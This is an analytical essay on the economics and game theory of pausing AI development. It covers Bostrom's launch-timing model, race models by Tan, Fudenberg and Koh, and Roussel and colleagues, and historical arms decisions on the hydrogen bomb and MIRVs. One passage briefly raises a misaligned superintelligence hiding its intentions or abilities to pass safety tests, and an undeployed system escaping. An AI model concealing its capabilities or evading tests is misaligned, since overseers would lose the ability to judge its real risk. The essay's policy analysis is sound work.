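Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing AI, thinks the appeal to option value proves too much. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, another user argued that AI would probably change the world irreversibly, so studying it longer first would make a bad permanent outcome less likely. Barnett answered that every action is irreversible in some sense and that large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. To him, the argument seems to reduce to a general rule of delaying large changes, which would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

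The reply was that people in the eighteenth century couldn't have used the extra time to learn what they needed to know, though delay might have been right if they could have. Another part of the reply was that industrialisation's overall success doesn't show that caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

Barnett's objection works against the slogan "preserve option value", which would apply to almost anything large. It is weaker against the base example, in which a laboratory should go ahead if it would learn nothing by waiting. The industrial revolution fits that case well, since people learned about factories and railways mostly by building them. The burden then falls on advocates of an AI pause to say what a year's delay would reveal and why development wouldn't reveal it sooner.

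### Bostrom's case for building fast and pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the deaths that delay would allow even without a rival. About 170,000 people die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today. On that view, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

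His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With safe superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97 percent is acceptable. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

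That calculation allows only launching now or never. When Bostrom allows waiting, the risk falls over time as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk of disaster and r the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. This amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19 percent. If it removes half, they should hold out for about 3.4 percent. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

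| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when research reduces risk at a moderate pace, because very slow research gives little reason to wait and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Valuing future years less can make the best wait much longer. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research cuts it by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after launch would also be twice as good, launching now is best again.

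Bostrom's practical advice depends on a further assumption about learning by doing. He expects moderate safety progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) exists, and then a burst of progress because researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause between building AGI and deploying it is 3.6 months if today's risk is 5 percent, 9.4 months if it is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

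If people could also bring AGI forward, those facing a 20 percent risk should skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. When the initial risk is unknown, tests in the five-year scenario lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. As in the theory of quasi-option value, tests help only if the people in charge would act on the results.

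### Objections to the premise and to pausing late

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's model leaving out future generations. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that if people were asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question mad and wouldn't answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

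In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people would be justified if the survivors lived 1,400 years. This makes the problem of consent more serious, because few people who accept risky surgery for themselves would accept such a launch.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom calls this a deniability clause. A commenter on the LessWrong version complains that the conclusions mostly drop the condition "if you hold this view". A reply cites the words "for Existing People" in the title and says that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis.

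The numbers depend heavily on whether future people count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) puts the risk that humanity might rationally accept at around a few percent, and higher for selfish actors who value their own survival. Bostrom himself notes that, once future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Counting them removes most of the reason to hurry towards AGI, but not necessarily the reason to do much of the safety work after AGI exists, during a far longer pause.

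A late pause has problems even for someone who accepts the premise. The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on an assumed burst of safety progress. The model also places all the risk of an AI disaster at launch, so building AGI and studying it in the laboratory carries none. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch. If an undeployed system could escape, building it quickly and studying it at length would expose people to the danger when they knew least about it. Haggstrom, writing about Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its intentions or abilities. Such a system would pass tests more often than its true risk warranted, which would undermine the rule for responding to test results.

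Pausing earlier isn't obviously safer. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ends. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, and a temporary moratorium could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up some of its lead by pausing, since such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

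That limit is also the weakness of his plan. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly ahead. A 3.6-month pause might fit within that lead. But the 1.3-year pause he recommends at higher risks is longer than even the six to nine months that Sacks estimated for America's lead over China, so it would require rivals to slow down too.

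## Game-theoretic models with a rival

The laboratory in the base example can wait a year because nobody else builds dangerous AI in the meantime. A rival could defeat the purpose of waiting by winning the prize first or by causing the disaster itself. Economists have modelled both possibilities and reached different conclusions about whether a worse danger makes rivals more careful. Much of the difference depends on how each side expects the other to respond if it stops.

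### Preemption and mutual delay

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would because a rival may act first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed it in 1985 for firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. In an invented example, adopting first is worth 80 in year 5, 65 in year 4, 50 in year 3 and 35 in year 2, while adopting second is always worth 35. Both firms would like to be first in year 5. But a firm that expects its rival to adopt in year 5 does better by adopting in year 4, which gives the rival a reason to adopt in year 3, and so on back to year 2, when adopting first is worth no more than adopting second. The threat of preemption therefore eliminates the extra 45 that the first adopter would have gained by waiting until year 5.

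Firms may still delay investing when they have a rival. Helen Weeds (2002) studied two firms competing for a patent of uncertain value through research that might fail. According to Tan's summary in *The Suicide Region* (2025), both firms may wait if the patent's value fluctuates enough and the research is risky enough, even though the winner takes everything. Weeds compares them to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and delay the sprint. In her model, a firm whose research fails loses only what it invested. An AI disaster would be worse and would also hurt firms that had held back.

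### A disaster the rival may cause anyway

In the base example, waiting is worth 72 and racing now is worth 20. Let k be the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the rival builds it anyway and causes the disaster while the laboratory waits. AI is dangerous with probability 0.2 and a disaster costs 300, so waiting is now worth

72 − 0.2 × 300 × k = 72 − 60k

Racing is better only when k exceeds 52/60, or about 0.87, so a laboratory should keep waiting even if its rival is quite reckless.

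That limit is so high because the waiting laboratory still collects its full 90 if AI turns out to be safe. Suppose instead that the rival races with probability k whether or not AI is safe, and that a rival who races also takes the whole prize. Waiting is then worth 72(1 − k) − 60k, or 72 − 132k, and racing is better once k exceeds 0.39. More than half of the fall in waiting's value now comes from the lost prize.

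### Why a shared ruin may not deter

David Tan, a finance economist, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on it at all. In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The prize is V, deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deploys second still gets a share S of the prize. If it isn't, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

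leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, because a state that holds back suffers just as much from the other's mistake. It therefore drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

For leading to have a positive expected payoff, however, the prize has to be larger:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

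Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Suppose π is 0.8, D is 300, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. A state prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 87.5. If the prize is 50, leading has an expected payoff of −30 and following one of −60, so both states try to lead. If D were 3,000, deployment would have a positive expected payoff only above 762.5, but both states would still try to lead once the prize exceeded 12.5. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

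A larger loss from disaster can even speed up the race if each state believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. If D is the loss from a disaster, deploying first appears to reduce the state's expected loss by 0.1 × D, or 30. That is three times the cost of deployment, so the state would prefer to deploy first even if the prize for winning were very small. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

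Tan considers several ways to make waiting worthwhile again. A regulator could make the leader liable for a disaster, perhaps by requiring it to put up collateral. In the example, an extra liability of 300 would raise the point at which states try to lead from 12.5 to 87.5, which closes the suicide region. The states could also agree to share the prize. Promising the follower a quarter of it would raise that point only to 25, and the region doesn't close until the follower gets about 46 percent, a nearly equal split that a state expecting to win has little reason to accept.

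Reliable monitoring helps while it shows that the rival is years from deployment, but it can backfire near the end of the race, because a state that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, unless it leads governments to impose liability or sharing. In his model, the disaster alone changes only the states' estimate of D, which has already dropped out.

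Tan's December 2025 abstract presented the model as an explanation of why the United States and China were speeding up when option theory predicts delay. It also said that the race "can only be halted if the cost of ruin is internalized." Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, dropped both claims from the abstract and presented a general result about races with shared catastrophes. The new abstract adds that the suicide region widens as the cost of ruin rises, and names liability and prize-sharing as complementary remedies. Tan was right to remove "only", since the earlier draft already included prize-sharing as an alternative.

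### When a larger disaster does deter

Tan compares leading with following, so somebody always deploys. He leaves the value of the option to wait to future research. Adding an identical rival to the base example shows what this omits. Assume that a laboratory that races alone takes the whole prize. If both race, they have equal chances of winning it. If both wait, they learn the truth and have equal chances next year. A disaster reduces each laboratory's payoff by 300, whoever causes it. The table gives the laboratory's expected payoff.

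| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | 36 | −60 |
| Laboratory races | 20 | −20 |

Tan finds that if the rival races, racing is better by 40, and that this margin stays the same if a disaster costs 3,000. If the rival waits, waiting is better by 16, or by 556 if a disaster costs 3,000. The laboratory should therefore wait if the chance that its rival races is below 0.29, or below 0.93 if a disaster costs 3,000. A worse disaster thus strongly deters the laboratory from racing unless it is nearly certain that its rival will race.

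The table has two equilibria: both laboratories wait, or both race. In either case, neither would gain by changing its choice alone, but both are much better off if they both wait. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, while he takes the rival's acceleration for granted. If so, the dispute is about whether a race already under way can still be stopped.

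### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can react to each other. Both advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster given that none has happened yet, depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but there is no further risk once both firms have stopped.

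Fudenberg and Koh show that the frontier, meaning the more advanced firm's technology, ends up between a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling is the point where, if the firms are level, the percentage gain in profit from going a little further alone no longer exceeds the hazard rate. Neither firm goes past it, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this at once and have no reason to continue alone. The floor is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as that firm would, because in this model a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from advancing.

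One of their examples is a contest for market share. The value of a firm's technology grows at rate β, and γ measures how strongly its market share responds to being ahead. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling is where

β + γ/2 = λ₀e^(κt), or 0.8 = 0.2e^(0.4t), so t = ln(4)/0.4 ≈ 3.5

and the floor is where

β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) = λ₀e^(κt), or 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t), so t ≈ 1.9

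If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did (γ = 0), the floor and the ceiling would both be about 1.0. Competition therefore pushes the frontier roughly two to three and a half times as far. The cumulative chance of disaster is 22 percent by the time the frontier reaches 1.0, 44 percent by 1.9 and 78 percent by 3.5. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these numbers, both firms go all the way to the ceiling, so the race stops by itself but still carries a 78 percent chance of disaster.

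More danger shortens this race, contrary to Tan's result. If the initial hazard were 0.4, the ceiling would fall to about 1.7, and at 0.8 neither firm would start. The results differ because a firm that stops at the ceiling makes its rival stop too, whereas Tan's follower can do nothing about the leader's disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out an exception. If existing technology stays dangerous after everyone has stopped, a severe but constant hazard doesn't restrain firms, because they expect to lose everything anyway.

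The ceiling also depends on each firm seeing the other stop. If the news is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and if the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In another example, even when a disaster comes after one unit of time on average, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average. A firm will stop even if its rival has only a small chance of noticing before a disaster, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. When news arrives quickly, firms can pass the ceiling only briefly, with each hoping that the other will stop first.

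Doubt about the rival's rationality does more harm than delayed news. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival might be an irrational type that never stops racing. In the same example, with an average news delay of two units, every equilibrium is a race to ruin if each firm thinks the other has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as this perceived chance rises. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

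Slightly better monitoring could destroy an agreement to stop racing that much better monitoring would support. If each firm gives the other an 8 percent chance of being rational, they can agree to stop together when news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop. A firm is willing to stop first only if news takes less than 0.56 units.

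### When a pause can end at any time

Few pauses in AI are permanent, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting each firm choose any speed between zero and full speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a constant speed g, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate rises or stays the same as the gap grows, and the danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing here means advancing together with the threshold.

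A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing adds capability faster than pacing does, by 1 − g per unit of time. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival will race in any case, a firm gains (1 − g)α by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. They find three regions:

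| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two values | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 0.345. If the rival keeps racing, a firm slightly ahead that paces until the rival catches up gets only 0.340. This small loss from slowing down alone is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race.

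Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed. Pacing also has to start in time. Firms can always pause in this model, but if a long race has already pushed the frontier far above the threshold, the leader races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the existing danger meanwhile.

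Secret progress makes cheating more attractive. Suppose rivals see a model only after a lag of L, when its maker deploys it. A firm can then race unnoticed during the lag and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time, which would give a cheating firm a lead of about 0.30. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside companies could shorten the lag, which is a strategic argument for the first step of Amodei's plan.

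The ability to resume racing changes a firm's reasons for stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops at the ceiling because its own stop is final and its rival will then stop for good. If firms could start again, threats to resume could sustain races beyond the ceiling or lead firms to stop well below it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a similar threat can support permanent pacing: each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops pacing. The threat works in the middle region because racing is a credible response there.

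The two papers differ in more than whether a stop is permanent or resumable, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of resumption. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard depends only on the frontier and vanishes once both firms stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it depends on the gap between capability and safety and continues during a pause. This later model also lets safety improve on its own and allows intermediate speeds. A clean test would add resumption to the earlier model and change nothing else, and Fudenberg and Koh say they are working on that question.

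### When leader and laggard both gain from a moratorium

The firms in both of those models are equally good at development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

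The table uses their formulas to show how large C must be before each state prefers to pause, assuming that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the technology is fairly predictable. In the right-hand column, the frontrunner would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states chose the same policy.

| | States level | Frontrunner ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | always |
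| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Suppose that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), as in the base example. Two evenly matched states then have two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, so each needs assurance that the other will pause. If one state is ahead, it will pause, but the laggard will race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Once C passes 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. A lead therefore makes a moratorium harder to start, because the laggard needs a stronger reason to join, but easier to keep, because the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does.

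The winner's advantage matters a great deal. If a safe loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a safe win (W = 0.7), the laggard pauses once C reaches about 2.2, and a moratorium works at 3. The actual size of the advantage depends partly on how quickly followers catch up, which has to be measured. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps: doubling it in the formulas lowers the two values for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

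The conclusion depends on Roussel and colleagues' generous assumption that even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins without any risk. A real moratorium might end without anyone having learned how to build superintelligence safely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly believe a catastrophe would be very harmful, but most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including a US executive order on AI safety that Trump has since revoked.

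According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the 2022 working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies a race to implement a risky technology in which waiting permits further learning. The two-laboratory version of the base example shows why learning matters more when there is a rival. A lone laboratory should wait if a year of research has at least a 0.13 chance of settling the question. If a rival is certain to wait as well, the chance must be above 0.73 for waiting to be better than racing alone now, which is worth 20. This is because both laboratories get 36 if the research succeeds, but if it fails they race next year for an expected payoff of −24 each. The required chance is higher with a rival because a laboratory that waits has to compete for next year's prize, while one that races alone now takes this year's.

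### Flexibility against commitment

Quasi-option value is an argument for pauses that a laboratory can end whenever it likes. When a pause is easier to end, the laboratory gives up less by starting it, but the pause also reassures others less, because its rival knows the laboratory can resume.

In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory can sometimes do better by giving up its option to resume. Suppose that it can either pause for a year or quit for good in a way its rival can verify. If it quits, the rival no longer faces a competitor and does best by waiting and learning. The laboratory that quit then gets 0, provided that the rival's success doesn't hurt it. A resumable pause is worth 36 if the rival also pauses and −60 if the rival races, so it beats quitting only if the probability that the rival races is below 0.375. A laboratory with little trust in its rival may therefore prefer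 to quit for good, although a state that regards the rival's victory as a disaster in itself would not.

One compromise is a notice period, in which each side promises to announce any restart, say, three months in advance. If each side can restart within that time, neither needs to fear an announced restart, and both can still resume. But a notice period also delays the response to cheating, and pacing depends on the fear of that response when the effective hazard is in the middle region. Each side's duty to give notice should therefore end as soon as the other breaks the pause. A notice period also does not prevent secret restarts, which only monitoring could reveal.

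### What the models cannot show

The models don't determine which equilibrium rivals will end up in. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, pacing and racing are both consistent with rational behaviour at an effective hazard of 0.9. Which one occurs may depend on history, communication and habit, which the equations don't include.

These models also barely address quasi-option value. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know how the hazard depends on the technology, so they have nothing to learn about how dangerous AI is. In Tan's model, safety improves with time, but he compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single choice. Neither advocates of restraint nor advocates of racing can therefore use these results to show whether waiting would teach enough.

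The results also depend on who the players are. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder. They also point out that governments aren't single decision-makers, since a party facing an election may prefer a policy that is worse for the country in the long run.

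Even the value of openness depends on what the rivals learn about each other. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, seeing a rival's internal progress makes pacing easier to sustain. A laboratory may be tempted to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has done so, and the same inspection could reveal either.

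## The historical record of arms decisions

The firms in most of those models know how dangerous their technology is and can usually see when a rival stops, but governments deciding about new weapons have had to guess at both. Critics warned that the first American tests of a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and of missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1968 would permanently rule out an agreement. Critics of the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the battleship-building holiday that began in 1922 warned that stopping would destroy a capability the country might need again.

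### The first hydrogen bomb test

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in forms of hydrogen, and adding fuel increases its power with no obvious limit. President Truman ordered work on one in January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, although nobody yet knew how to build it. By early 1952 American scientists had a promising design, and the government planned a full-scale test for 1 November, a few days before a presidential election. That April the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the panel, and its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research.

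At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The United States could then check whether the Soviets kept their word without having to send inspectors, though Bush stressed that he meant the proposal only as an illustration. John Ferguson of the department's planning staff objected that the United States had always insisted on disclosure and verification first, and that a ban without inspection would suggest they weren't essential. Paul Nitze, who headed that staff, doubted that a general "standstill" in arms was practical, because the two sides would have to agree on what counted as parity in matters such as replacements and training.

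The panel developed Bush's idea in a memorandum on the timing of the test, later printed in the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*. The panel regarded the test as a point of no return. A successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and give their government an urgent reason to match it. Hydrogen bombs on both sides might leave the United States worse off, because it and its allies had more targets suited to such a weapon. The panel also thought that America's large lead in atomic bombs allowed it to wait and see whether an agreement was possible.

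Nitze argued that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviets would use it to catch up and then break it with a test of their own. He doubted that Americans would always be able to detect a violation from outside the Soviet Union, and he hoped that having the hydrogen bomb first might frighten the Soviets into a disarmament agreement. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Truman never saw it. The test went ahead and destroyed the island where it took place.

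The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. The American device was not yet a usable weapon. It weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected that they could not stockpile hydrogen bombs until about 18 months after a successful test.

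Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed about whether a postponement would have put the lead at risk. Strauss thought that a country which started after a successful Soviet test might never have had time to catch up. York compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had plenty of time to build their own bombs. Their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile. *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb*, a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, who was the panel's secretary, summarises York's argument. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) adds that without the American test to spur them on, the Soviets would probably have built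 their true hydrogen bomb much later.

The test may also have helped the Soviets directly, because its fallout carried traces of the design. Hirsch and Mathews argue in *The H-Bomb* (1990) that analysis of this debris gave the secret away. Most later evidence is against this, as Soviet equipment was probably not good enough. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

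Historians mostly doubt that a postponement would have led to a ban. Barton Bernstein, who wrote the most detailed study of the panel's proposal, thinks Truman would have rejected it. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), finds that the Soviet programme was proceeding independently and that Moscow was unlikely to respond well. Sakharov believed that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and pressed on either way. Bundy, who doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed, still calls the idea a possible missed opportunity because only a ban before the first test could have kept these weapons out of the world, and neither government ever raised the question with the other.

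Stalin died four months after the test. Postponing the test into the spring of 1953 would have let a new American president make the offer to new Soviet leaders, who agreed to an armistice in Korea that July. The panel couldn't have predicted Stalin's death, but the chance of such news is one reason waiting can be valuable. The offer would still have come late, because Soviet scientists were months away from their August test, and the two governments would first have had to settle whether a ban covered a bomb that was only partly thermonuclear.

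If York is right, a six-month delay would have done the United States very little military harm, so even a small chance of a ban could have justified it. The country could probably have regained the lost lead. The political damage might have been much greater, and a president who had given up the lead might not have recovered from it. Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks any president would have been severely damaged if he had decided alone to stay out and the Soviets had then appeared to break through.

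### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States first flew missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to release several warheads towards different targets. One purpose was to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Critics in the Senate, led by Edward Brooke, wanted to stop the tests while a ban was still possible. Satellite images show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The surest sign that a country has MIRVs is a flight test, which a rival can observe, so a ban on testing had to come before the tests were complete.

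MIRVs also increased the reward for attacking first. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's. With ten warheads per missile, it could target every enemy silo with only 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Real missiles are less reliable, but the effect is in the same direction. MIRVs make both sides more vulnerable and give each a stronger reason to fire before it loses its missiles, as in the theoretical models of preemption.

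The United States and the Soviet Union began arms talks in November 1969. By the following spring, each had proposed a ban on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) that suited itself, and neither accepted the other's terms. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, so that its engineers could still learn what the Americans already knew. The United States began deploying MIRVs in June 1970, and the SALT I agreement of May 1972 limited missile launchers but not the warheads on them. A treaty signed the same day restricted missile defences to a few sites, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States had already deployed them.

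The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in about 1975, so the American lead lasted roughly five years. The Soviets also had larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. By the early 1980s they had 308 of their heaviest type, each with up to ten warheads, for a total of up to 3,080 to aim at 1,054 American silos. American strategists spent much of that period worrying about this danger, which had grown out of an American invention. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, told reporters he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

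Kissinger argued in his memoirs that the Soviets had shown no serious interest in a ban on MIRVs, and that MIRVs were among the few programmes with which the United States could offset a rapid Soviet build-up, though his regret is often read as an admission that a ban was available. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation who became a historian of the period, thought that neither side's offer was a serious attempt at agreement and that the governments had missed a chance. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) attributes the outcome to domestic politics, because the system served so many purposes for so many offices that few officials had a reason to oppose it. More recently, John Maurer has argued that Nixon's officials used arms control to limit the kinds of weapon in which the Soviets were ahead, while keeping the technical competition in which America was ahead, which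 would mean that the lack of a limit on MIRVs was partly deliberate.

The United States eventually reversed its own decision. In 2014, 44 years after the first deployment, it removed the extra warheads from the last of its land-based missiles, though it kept the ability to put some of them back. But it could not reverse the spread of the technology. A 1993 treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads in both the United States and Russia, but it never took effect, and Russia and China both deploy such missiles today. The case supports the argument that racing can close off an agreement, although the United States had the least desire to trade away its advantage when it could have done so most easily, while no other country had the technology.

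### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They did so without a signed treaty or inspections. The Pentagon had been studying the consequences of a halt since the previous winter. The Department of Defense's *The Effect of a Total Suspension or Cessation of Nuclear Testing* (1958) describes a panel that tried to predict how advanced each country's weapons would be if all testing stopped that September.

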